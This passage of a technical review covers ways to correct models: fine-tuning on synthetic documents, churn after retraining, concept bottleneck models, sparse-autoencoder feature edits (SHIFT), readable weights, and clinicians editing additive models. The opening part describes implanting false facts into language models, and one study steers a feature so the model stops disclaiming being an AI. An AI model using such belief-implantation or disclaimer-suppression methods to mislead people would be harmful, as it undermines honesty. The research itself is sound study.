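Detection does not prove that the model treats a fact as false. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages did, and the classifier may have picked up traces of that. But the obvious errors also held up worst in conversation. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a passage.

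Much of the method's success seems to come from the variety of the documents. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. More variety made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved results on tests of indirect consequences. AlphaEdit, by contrast, did not improve consistently when they gave it more rewordings of each fact.

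The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. The method requires a subject, a relation and a new answer, so Slocum and colleagues had to break a story of several paragraphs into single sentences, some of which were too long for it to handle well. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about complicated corrections than about simple ones, such as a change of prime minister. They also used only false facts. A real update about a recent event would most resemble the facts in the first row of the table, which were the easiest to implant.

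*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a less favourable result. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the attitudes that models expressed in answers to direct questions, but not their behaviour on practical tasks or their answers to loosely related questions. Fine-tuning on political conversations did affect a practical task. Documents may work better for a specific fact than for an attitude, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

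Document fine-tuning can also make a model mention a fact too often. Slocum and colleagues taught one model that the drug Relyvrio had shown strong trial results and won unanimous approval. When asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model mentioned Relyvrio. Mixing in web pages and starting each synthetic document with a special marker reduced this effect, but the final models still mentioned the subjects of the implanted facts somewhat more often than the original model did.

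### Cases that a new model newly gets wrong

A model trained again from the start can be more accurate on average and still get cases wrong that the old model got right. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines the churn between two models A and B as

churn = (cases for which A and B make different predictions) / (all cases)

Churn is the share of cases on which two models' predictions differ. If model A is 90% accurate and model B is 91% accurate, churn can be as low as 1%, when B differs from A only by correcting some of its mistakes, or as high as 19%, when the two models never make a mistake on the same case. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, and notes that churn cannot be determined from accuracy alone.

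Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how often two models that classify molecules or materials disagree when trained on different random samples from the same training set. Across nine datasets, the two models' accuracy differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases.

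On the BACE dataset, the models differed in accuracy by 1.8 points on average and disagreed on 16.1% of molecules. With only two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so the more accurate model must have corrected about 9% of the other's predictions and introduced errors in about 7%. The models were trained on random samples, any two of which share only about 40% of the training examples, so refitting a model on mostly unchanged records would probably change fewer predictions.

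For language models, Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted the harmful part of churn, which they call negative flips:

negative flip rate = (right before and wrong now) / (right before)

The comparison is between older and newer versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The results below are for 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

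| Update | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | -0.6 | 29.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% |

Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 questions correctly, and Qwen3 got 365 of those wrong. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, because the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning and the losses were concentrated where the old model had been unsure. On a school mathematics test, where the models did write out their reasoning, the share of correct answers lost ranged from 2.6% to 23.6%. These updates also changed much more than a few facts, so they show how many correct answers a new version of a model loses, not how many would be lost by retraining to fix one mistake.

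On questions that a correction should not affect, churn is the share of answers that change and locality is the share that stay the same, so a locality score of 95% means 5% churn. Researchers routinely measure this for weight edits but seldom for retrained models, which makes retraining look safer than the evidence justifies. A fair comparison would require asking the old model, an edited version and a retrained one the same unrelated questions.

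Several methods reduce churn. Prastalo and Jablonka trained several models on different samples and averaged their predictions, which cut churn by 40% to 54% without lowering accuracy but multiplied the computation required. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposes reducing negative flips in image classifiers by preserving the old model's margins, the distances between its confident predictions and the point where they would change. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, keep both the old and new models and combine their predictions.

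Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they report in detail, by 1.8 points on a programming test, or about three of 164 problems. A team that retrains a model to remove a mistake also needs to make sure that such methods don't restore it, because the old model still makes that mistake.

Retrieval has the same problem when engineers replace the search component. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies individual searches that get worse after such a replacement, even when the new component is better on average.

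### Cost, data and time

The next table compares what one correction requires. The times for weight edits and LocFT-BF come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, while the cost of synthetic documents comes from the study of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Way | Data for one correction | Reported cost | Extra cost for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT or AlphaEdit | A subject, a relation and a new answer | 9 to 14 seconds | None |
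| LocFT-BF | A question and answer, trained with many others | 0.2 to 1 second | None |
| Synthetic documents | About 40,000 generated documents | $16 to $80 to write them, plus fine-tuning | None |
| Retrieval | A stored question and answer | Very little | Up to double the time |
| Retraining | The full training data | About 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 | None |

AlphaEdit would need about ten hours to make 3,000 corrections to Llama-3-8B, and LocFT-BF would need about 14 minutes. The difference hardly matters for a single urgent correction. Before any corrections are made, AlphaEdit needs a sample of existing facts to protect, and someone must choose which weights LocFT-BF will train, although Yang and colleagues found that simple rules based on a smaller model worked well for larger ones.

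Synthetic documents suit a small number of important facts. At $16 to $80 each, 3,000 corrections would cost $48,000 to $240,000 before any training. A team could spend less on plausible facts, for which 2,000 to 10,000 documents were often enough. Slocum and colleagues could also reuse a smaller set of documents many times for such facts, but reuse made the result much weaker for some obvious errors.

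A set of 40,000 documents contains about 20 million tokens, and Llama 3's original training data contained 750,000 times as many. Few organisations can repeat training on that scale, so most would have to wait for the developer's next model. Thede and colleagues chose a five-month period for WikiBigEdit because that is a typical interval between releases. With retrieval, a stored correction can take effect as soon as someone adds it, so retrieval is the fastest option when users are already getting a wrong answer.

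None of these figures include the time needed to check the result, which may be much longer than the correction itself takes.

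## Neural networks with components that people can read and edit

Someone who edits a language model's weights by formula, or retrains it, never judges the part that changes. Several research groups have looked for ways to get neural networks with parts that an expert can judge, as a doctor judges the asthma term in an additive model. Some build these parts in during training, and others look for them in a trained network.

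### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes each prediction in two steps. A network first looks at the input, such as an X-ray, and predicts a list of concepts that people have named, such as bone spurs. A smaller model then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, ĉ is the list of predicted concepts and ŷ is the final prediction. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such models to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays using ten concepts, and to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs using 112 concepts. On the X-rays, the best concept models had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.418 compared with 0.441, on a scale of grades from 0 to 3). On the birds, the best concept model misidentified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

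If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct that concept and let the model recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The simulated expert always gave the recorded value, so the result doesn't account for human mistakes.

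Such a correction applies to one case. The next X-ray goes through the same model, which may make the same mistake again. To change how the model treats every case, an editor has to change f. If f is linear, the score for each class is

score = b + w1 s1 + w2 s2 + ... + wk sk

where s1 to sk are the concept scores and w1 to wk are that class's weights. This is an additive model whose inputs are concepts. Suppose a classifier gives the concept "cat" a weight of 0.8 for the class "keyboard", because cats sat beside the keyboards in its training photographs. Correcting the cat score in one photograph changes the prediction for that photograph only, while setting the weight to zero removes the concept from the keyboard score for all photographs.

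### Removing concepts to repair a classifier

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a way to turn a finished network into a model that people can edit like this. For each concept, they find a direction in the network's internal state, for example by comparing 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. They can also derive the direction from a written description, using a model called CLIP that represents images and text in the same space. The concept's score for an image with internal state h is

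s_i = (h · c_i) / (c_i · c_i)

where c_i is the concept's direction. They then train a linear model on these scores.

To test whether people could repair such models, the researchers gave nine classifiers to each of 30 volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers. The classifiers were trained and tested on photographs from MetaShift, a dataset that allows control over what appears beside an object. Each classifier distinguished five classes. In one class, every training photograph contained an extra object, such as a cat beside every keyboard, but the test photographs did not.

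The participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and removed those they thought would hinder the model elsewhere. They saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine tasks. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts per classifier and took 34 seconds. The table gives the average accuracy on the affected class.

| Change to the classifier | Accuracy on the affected class |
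|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random removal of the same number of concepts | 60.4% |
| Removal by participants | 71.9% |
| Removal by a program that could see test accuracy | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning on photographs from the new setting | 82.4% |

The participants' edits improved accuracy about half as much as fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning needed photographs from the new setting, which the participants did not have, so editing is most useful to a team that cannot collect them. All 30 participants improved accuracy on average across the tasks, but only eight improved it in every task.

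The results varied widely between tasks. The participants' edits raised accuracy on keyboards from 52.0% to 78.7%, but accuracy on televisions, which had appeared with fireplaces in training, rose only from 42.0% to 45.9%. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on televisions to 88.0%. The participants did better than fine-tuning in three tasks. In one of these, recognising paintings, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 58.0% to 52.0%.

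Every classifier had a planted flaw, and the instructions suggested removing concepts that seemed unrelated to the class. The study is therefore good evidence that people can recognise an irrelevant concept when one is present, but it does not measure how often they would damage a model without a flaw.

In a separate test, Yuksekgonul and colleagues themselves removed the weight known to cause the errors in ten tasks, which raised average accuracy only from 65.6% to 68.6%. Removing a large positive weight also lowers the class's score on photographs that do belong to it, so they also tried scaling up the remaining positive weights to restore the original total. For example, if the weights were 2, 1 and 1 and the editor removed the 2, the other two would each become 2. With this adjustment, accuracy reached 75.0%, so most of the improvement came from the rescaling.

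### Information that bypasses the edited concept

Deleting a concept's weight may leave part of its effect in other concepts, as with correlated features in an additive model. Suppose the directions for "dog" and "pet" have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, and both concepts have a weight of 0.5. A dog that adds 2 to the dog score also adds 1.2 to the pet score, which raises the class's score by 1.6 in total. Deleting the dog weight reduces that increase to 0.6, all of it from the pet score.

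Information can also bypass the concepts through a side channel that uses the network's full internal state. Developers often add one when the named concepts are not enough for accurate predictions. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 kinds of object, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' concept model was 52.0% accurate, while the original network was 70.1% accurate. Adding a side channel raised the concept model's accuracy to 68.0%. But the side channel can still respond to a dog after an editor has deleted "dog" from the concepts. In the test with a known culprit, removal and rescaling brought accuracy to 71.3% with a side channel and 75.0% without one, although the two models had started almost level. In the user study, the two versions improved by almost the same amount, so the side channel does not always weaken an edit.

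Even without a side channel, a concept score can carry information that its name does not describe. A network might use 0.91 and 0.97 for two patients who both have bone spurs, with the difference indicating something else about their knees. Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that models tend to store extra information in their concepts when the named ones are insufficient for the task. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as

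leakage = max(accuracy of the model - best accuracy possible from the true concepts, 0)

If predictions made from all the true concepts can be right at most 80% of the time and the model is right 86% of the time, the extra six percentage points must come from leaked information.

Leakage can make an accurate correction harmful. In an invented example, the right score for a bird is 2, and the model calculates it as 2 × (red wing) + r, where r comes from a side channel. The model estimates "red wing" at 0.4 when the true value is 1, but training has led to an r of 1.2, which makes up the difference, so the score is right. If an expert corrects "red wing" to 1, r stays at 1.2 and the score rises to 3.2.

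Koh and colleagues saw this happen in a model trained with little emphasis on the concepts, where replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the model's error. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can still be benign, because it keeps a model accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. Leakage is benign only if corrections do not overwrite the leaked information and the information about each concept stays in that concept's own part of the representation.

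Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that conditions of this kind do not rule out harm, even when they hold almost exactly. They also tested bird classifiers with side channels, using 80 sets of 50 concepts and correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. They first used an existing remedy, which trains the model to perform well once an expert has corrected every concept. It worked when every concept was corrected, but in 91.2% of the orders the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. An expert who checks only a few concepts could stop at such a point.

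They then added a penalty for every single correction that increases the loss:

penalty = average of max(0, loss after the correction - loss before it)

This reduced the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The share counts even tiny increases in loss, but the average size of the worst increase fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, so most of the remaining harm was very small.

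### Sparse autoencoders

A language model has no list of named concepts, and nobody could write a complete one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that looks for readable features in a finished model. It splits an internal state x into

x = f1(x) v1 + f2(x) v2 + ... + fn(x) vn + b + ε(x)

Each v is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε is the part of the state that the SAE does not reproduce. Training minimises the size of ε plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty keeps most feature strengths at zero for any one text.

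In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the state had numbers. The error term still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the states.

People label a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. Machine-learning researchers rated randomly chosen SAE features 52.8 out of 100 for interpretability on average, compared with 32.6 for randomly chosen neurons. To switch off feature i, an editor sets f_i to zero while the model runs, which subtracts f_i(x) v_i from the state and leaves the error term unchanged.

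### Switching off features with SHIFT

Marks and colleagues used these features in a method called SHIFT. A program first estimates how much each feature affects a classifier's answers and lists the most important ones. A person then reads these and switches off any that are irrelevant to the task. The developer can then retrain the classifier to recover any lost accuracy.

The researchers tested SHIFT on a classifier that labels the subject of a biography as a professor or a nurse. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier was a single linear layer trained on Pythia-70M's internal states. The program listed 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including one that responded to female-associated words in biographies of women. They kept others, such as one that responded to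 "RN" and "nurse".

The test biographies contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is the share of answers that match the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender would score about 50%. The worst group is whichever of the four groups the classifier gets wrong most often.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
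|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features switched off, then retrained on the original biographies | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Separate classifier trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited and retrained classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data contained no male nurses or female professors. When a team drops a feature from an additive model and refits the model, correlated features can absorb its effect. Here, however, gender accuracy fell further after retraining, probably because the 55 features included most of the stand-ins for gender. The retraining changed only the final linear layer. Fine-tuning the whole language model on the same biographies might have created new gender features, but this experiment did not test that.

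Human judgement appears to have helped. Marks and colleagues also had a program choose the 55 features with the largest effect on gender predictions, using labelled, balanced biographies. Profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9%. They could not run the same test with neurons, because almost none of the neurons could be interpreted. However, the researchers who judged the features had also designed the experiment and knew that gender was the problem, which made their task easier than looking for an unknown flaw.

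Later evaluations have mostly automated the human part. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeated SHIFT on the larger Gemma-2-2B with a language model as the judge, and again improved a biased classifier. *SAEBench* (2025) turns the method into a score for comparing SAEs:

score = (accuracy after switching off - original accuracy) / (best achievable accuracy - original accuracy)

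By this formula, the 55 edits in the biography experiment score (88.5 - 61.9) / (93.0 - 61.9), or 0.86. *SAEBench* selects the features automatically, so its scores measure how well an SAE separates gender from profession, not how well people choose what to remove.

### When a feature's label does not match its effect

The texts in which a feature is strongest show what activates it, but an editor also needs to know how it affects the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both and found that few features score highly on both. They studied steering, which adds a feature's direction to the model's state to change its output. Steering was two to three times as effective when they discarded features with little effect on the output.

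A label can also be right for one strength of a feature and wrong for another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest texts were disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. At high strength the disclaimers disappeared, although the label implied that they would become more common. At half that strength, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. In a cleaner example, strengthening a feature in Gemma-2-2B turned a disclaimer into a coherent answer written as "we". A search through 50 Qwen features found no further coherent switches. The researchers do not conclude that such switches are rare, because Qwen's answers were already becoming incoherent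 at the strengths that changed its style.

Suppressing several features together can cause side effects that suppressing each one alone does not. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features that they had labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. The model could still write a soup recipe or explain how to change a tyre when they suppressed any one of the three, but when they suppressed all three, it wrote grammatical sentences with placeholders where the ingredients and tools should have been.

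The combined change, which suppressed three features, was almost twice as large as each single change, so its size might have caused the damage. To check, the researchers pushed the model's state equally far in random directions. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random changes, so size alone does not explain it. The usual automatic checks for repetition and length missed some of the damage. They found no problems in sets of answers whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

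Steering pushes the model's state by a fixed amount at every token, even where the feature is absent, while SHIFT removes only what is present. SHIFT may therefore do less damage, but it switched off 55 features at once. The biography classifier had only one task, so its accuracy could not show whether other abilities were damaged. An engineer who edited a chatbot this way would need to test it on many unrelated tasks.

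An edit can also remove too little. *Many Are My Names* (2026) warns that switching off one feature may leave the same information in other features. An engineer who switches off a single gender feature and sees no change cannot conclude that the model doesn't use gender.

### Editing readable weights

SAEs describe the model's internal states. Some researchers have instead tried to make its weights readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights set to zero. The part of the network needed for a given task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained one by one, which is not true of ordinary models. But a single weight can contribute to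 several tasks, so editing it for one may affect the others.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, started from an ordinary model with 67 million weights and split each weight matrix into simple parts:

W ≈ u1 v1ᵀ + u2 v2ᵀ + ... + un vnᵀ

For an input x, part i contributes u_i (v_i · x). The row v_i determines how strongly the part responds, and the column u_i determines what it adds to the output. The parts are trained so that only a few of them matter for any one text.

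They then edited one part by hand, changing its column u so that the model predicted different emoticons. The effect on the matrix's output for any input is

change = (u_new - u_old)(v · x)

ROME also changes a matrix by the product of one column and one row, but a program computes the column and row from the requested fact. Bushnaq and colleagues instead chose an existing part after studying what it did. They describe their edit as a proof of concept and suggest that better edits could avoid side effects by taking the other parts into account.

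The labels on these parts can also be wrong. If a part is unimportant for some text, weakening or removing it should hardly change the model's predictions for that text. The researchers used a program to search for combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal would change the predictions most. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after about 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. An editor is unlikely to find the worst combination by accident, but cannot assume that every combination is safe to remove.

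*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a score for how local an edit to readable components is. The score is 1 if the edit changes only the intended features and close to 0 if it disturbs many others. Dividing it by the score for random edits shows whether choosing the components carefully made any difference.

### Which guarantees carry over from additive models

The next table compares edits to an additive model with the three kinds of edit to a neural network. In the table, the concept model is linear and has no side channel, and the editor switches the SAE feature off instead of steering it.

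| Property of an additive model | Concept weight | SAE feature | Part of a weight matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The editor can calculate the exact change in the final score | Yes | No, only the change in one internal state | No, only the change in one matrix's output |
| Cases in which the component contributes nothing stay the same | Yes, but few images have a concept score of exactly zero | Yes | Yes, but v · x is seldom exactly zero |
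| The effects of separate edits add up | Yes, in the class score | No | No |
| The component's input is a recorded value | No | No | No |

Switching off an SAE feature changes nothing in texts where the feature is already at zero, which is most texts for most features. An engineer can therefore run the original model on a large collection of texts and list every one that the edit could affect. Steering, by contrast, could affect any text because it changes the model's state in all of them.

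The last row of the table matters most to an expert. In an additive model, the age function receives a patient's recorded age. In a concept model, the weight for "red wing" receives another network's estimate, which may be based on something other than the wing. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one type of place during training and another during testing. The concept models misidentified about 48% of the birds, compared with 63% for an ordinary network, so the concepts gave some protection. But the best concept model misidentified only 20% on ordinary photographs. The error rate for the concepts themselves was about 7% with the new backgrounds and 3% on ordinary photographs. Some of the concept scores probably depended on the background, and an editor looking only at the names and weights would not see this.

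## What happened when clinicians and data scientists edited additive models

Even when an additive model's inputs are recorded values, someone editing it can misread a graph, misjudge the medicine or remove a real pattern. Few studies have observed people making these decisions. Their edits are also hard to judge by accuracy on held-out cases, because a correct edit can lower that accuracy.

### Why a correct edit can lower the score

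Suppose a model predicts a probability of death p for every patient in a group, and a share r of them die in the test data. The model's average squared error for the group is

error = (p - r)² + r(1 - r)

The second term does not depend on the prediction, so the error is lowest when p equals the recorded rate, r. Any edit that moves p further from r raises the error, even if r is a poor guide to the decision.

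In an invented example, the patients with asthma in a hospital's records received intensive care, and 8% of them died. If they had stayed at home, 15% would have died. An editor raises the model's predicted risk of death for these patients from 8% to 15%.

| Prediction | Error on the hospital's records | Error if the patients had stayed at home |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (before the edit) | 0.0736 | 0.1324 |
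| 15% (after the edit) | 0.0785 | 0.1275 |

The edit is right for deciding whom to send home, but it scores worse on the hospital's own test data. A larger test set would not fix this, because it would only make the 8% estimate more precise.

Held-out cases can still expose overfitting. If a dip in a graph comes from chance in a few training patients, it will probably be absent from the held-out patients, and removing it will tend to raise the score. But the held-out records share the asthma distortion, so a lower score does not prove that an edit was wrong. Because an editor could use this argument to excuse any bad edit, it needs support from other evidence.

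| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from another place | A pattern caused by one site's habits or equipment | A distortion that both places share |
| Later cases from the same place | A pattern that ended when procedures changed | A distortion that continues |
| Causal evidence, such as a randomised trial | What would happen to patients under a different decision | Effects on kinds of patients outside the trial |
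| Patient outcomes with the edited model in use | Whether care improves | Which of several edits made the difference |

Testing the earthquake model that Hsiao and colleagues edited on cases from another place would mean using data from a second earthquake on different soil. This kind of test would be less useful for asthma, because if most hospitals treat patients with asthma quickly, records from another hospital, or from next year, will contain the same low death rate.

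*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* uses additive models to study treatment thresholds, which can provide causal evidence without a trial. If doctors treat patients just above a threshold but not those just below it, the two groups should otherwise be similar, so a jump in risk between them is evidence about the treatment's effect. Patient outcomes are the most direct evidence of whether editing a model helped, but care can improve for many reasons, so a hospital would need a comparison group whose doctors used the unedited model.

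### Eighty-five functions in four hours

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes how clinicians inspected an entire additive model. The researchers trained an EBM to predict which patients leaving intensive care would need to return or would die within three days. They used 15,589 stays at University Hospital Münster in Germany between 2006 and 2019, of which 5.7% were followed by one of these outcomes.

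The hospital's records produced 1,423 features, many of which summarised the same measurement over different periods. These were too many to inspect, so a program selected 80 single-feature functions, mainly by their importance, and then added five interaction terms.

The team consisted of a senior physician from the intensive care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data infrastructure, and the model's developer. Before looking at the graphs, they agreed on four kinds of problem. The inspection took four hours, or about three minutes per function.

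| Problem | Functions affected | Functions removed for this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces a disparity in health care | 0 | 0 |
| Contains an artefact of how the data arose | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Has no clear interpretation | 17 | 10 |

Some functions had more than one problem. In total, the team found problems in 33 functions, removed 18 and kept the other 15. They did not redraw any graphs. The final model used the remaining 67 functions.

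The clearest success involved five functions that used partial thromboplastin time (PTT), a test of how many seconds blood takes to clot. One predicted a lower risk for patients whose highest result in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. From the histograms shown with the graphs, the team recognised that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The low risk was an artefact of the old procedure for heart surgery patients and would not apply to future patients, so the team removed all five functions.

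The researchers scored all 18 removals together, so the effect of these five is unknown. They reserved the two most recent years for validation and testing, so the test cases probably came from after the change and could confirm this edit if the five were scored separately.

One function assigned a higher risk to patients with a hematocrit (the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells) between about 25% and 28.5% than to patients above or below that range, although doctors expect risk to rise as hematocrit falls. The paper describes this function as excluded in one place and lists it as kept in another. The team did keep the age function, although they could not explain its peak at 60.

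Finding no health care disparities during the inspection is weak evidence that the model had none. The team had no graphs for sex or the place a patient was admitted from because neither was among the selected features, and correlated features could still have carried their effects. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that automatic selection might have removed important confounders (features that influence both another feature and the outcome), making them impossible to detect during the inspection.

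### Whether the removals improved the model

Because few patients returned, the researchers' main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who return or die, and recall is the share of patients who return or die that the model flags. Random guessing would score about 0.06 if the test cases had the same 5.7% rate as the full dataset. The table also gives the ordinary AUC. The ± figures are standard deviations over five splits of the data by time.

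| Model | Area under precision-recall curve | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,423 single-feature functions | 0.151 ± 0.028 | 0.652 ± 0.034 |
| 80 selected functions | 0.130 ± 0.021 | 0.681 ± 0.026 |
| The same 80 plus five interaction terms | 0.113 ± 0.018 | 0.646 ± 0.010 |
| 67 functions left after inspection | 0.119 ± 0.020 | 0.680 ± 0.025 |

Whether the inspection improved the model depends on the baseline. The main score after inspection was 0.119, up from 0.113 for the model that the team inspected, but lower than the score of either model without interaction terms. The paper uses different baselines in its results and discussion sections. The results section reports that inspection lowered the precision-recall score and raised the AUC compared with a model using all the single-feature functions. The discussion reports that inspection improved performance on held-out data, which "suggests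 better generalization".

The improvement over the inspected model probably came from removing the interaction terms. Because an EBM fits its interactions last, deleting all five should roughly restore the 80-function model, which scored 0.130. The main score was 0.119 after the team also removed 13 single-feature functions, including the PTT functions, so those removals seem to have lowered it slightly. The team removed the interactions because it could not interpret them, but a data scientist could have dropped them without any medical knowledge.

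None of these differences is large compared with the uncertainty. The ranges within one standard deviation of the mean overlap, at 0.109 to 0.151 for the 80-function model, 0.095 to 0.131 for the inspected model and 0.099 to 0.139 for the final one. These figures are not enough to tell whether removing about a fifth of the functions helped or harmed the model's predictions. Scores on the same split may rise and fall together, so the models could still differ in performance despite the overlap, and comparing them split by split would be a more sensitive test.

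All the models also predicted poorly. To identify half of the patients who would return or die, the final model would have to flag about nine patients for every one it flagged correctly.

Hegselmann and colleagues used 19,108 stays from a US hospital as an external test. An EBM with the final set of features, except one they could not reproduce, had a precision-recall score of 0.221, compared with 0.232 for a less readable boosting model. They retrained both models on the US data, so the result shows that an EBM with these features can work elsewhere, but it does not test whether the functions learned in Münster would transfer, or whether removing the other 18 made them transfer better.

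### What the inspection team found difficult

Most functions had at least part of one of the four problems, so the team struggled to decide which to remove. They agreed to remove a function only if the problem was clear and affected ranges of values with many patients. Hegselmann and colleagues call this rule vague and expect that reviewers would often disagree about how to apply it.

The team also noticed that they tended to invent explanations for functions without clear evidence. A physician can probably think of a medical reason for many odd curves, so a plausible explanation is not enough to justify keeping a curve, or removing one because it might reflect a treatment effect.

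The team tended to trust the algorithm more to have found something useful when a function was harder to interpret. This makes inspection a weaker safeguard, because people are then least likely to challenge the functions they understand least. Seven of the 17 functions that the team labelled uninterpretable stayed in the model.

Part of the difficulty was that each graph isolated one or two features at the time of discharge, whereas doctors normally consider many measurements together with the patient's history. Some features, such as the spread of carbon dioxide readings over a day, are also uncommon in clinical practice. The team could often read the interaction graphs but not tell what they meant for a patient. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest letting clinicians select features they can interpret before the model is trained, and defining the model's use more clearly so that reviewers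 can agree on more specific rules for exclusion.

### Seven data scientists and a loan model

Wang and colleagues asked the seven data scientists they interviewed to try GAM Changer. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media, and all had built additive models for work. Each watched a short tutorial in a session of about an hour, then edited a model that predicted whether applicants to LendingClub, an online lender, would repay their loans. They got a list of suggested edits, such as making the credit score function monotone, but could edit the model however they liked.

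The participants liked the tool, rating it on average 6.14 on a seven-point scale for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7 for enjoyment. All seven gave top marks to the tools for making a function monotone and for deleting an effect. One participant liked being able to apply monotonicity to part of a graph, because insurance claims should fall with age among the young and rise among the old. Another wanted to delete the effects of missing values so that they would neither help nor hurt an applicant. A third thought the edit history would help in writing documentation for auditors.

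Participants disagreed about what to edit. The score for repaying a loan rose as an applicant's debt increased from 0% to 3% of income, stayed level up to 8%, then fell. One suggested task was to raise the score at the low end, but five participants thought the original pattern made sense because people with almost no debt may have little experience of repaying loans.

Two of the five raised the score anyway. One wanted the function to be monotone and thought other features, such as the number of open accounts, would capture inexperience. However, a hand edit leaves those features' functions unchanged. The other did not want the model to penalize people for having no debt. A third participant was uncomfortable with the change and would have consulted finance experts first. A fourth kept the general shape but smoothed out small bumps, which they attributed to overfitting.

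Better data might not have settled the disagreement. The participants who raised the score agreed that the pattern was plausible, but they also wanted the model to be simple or fair. In finance, there can also be a legal reason for such an edit. US lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and two participants said they had to remove counterintuitive patterns for this reason. Such an edit may be justified even if the original pattern was real and removing it lowers accuracy. The explanation would still be truthful, because the model would use the edited function.

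The participant who considered retraining more "objective" than editing trained several models with different settings, then chose those that were accurate and had the expected trends. This choice still relies on a person's expectations, but it is limited to models fitted to the data, while hand edits have no such limit. Another participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want", and said editors must be able to justify their changes.

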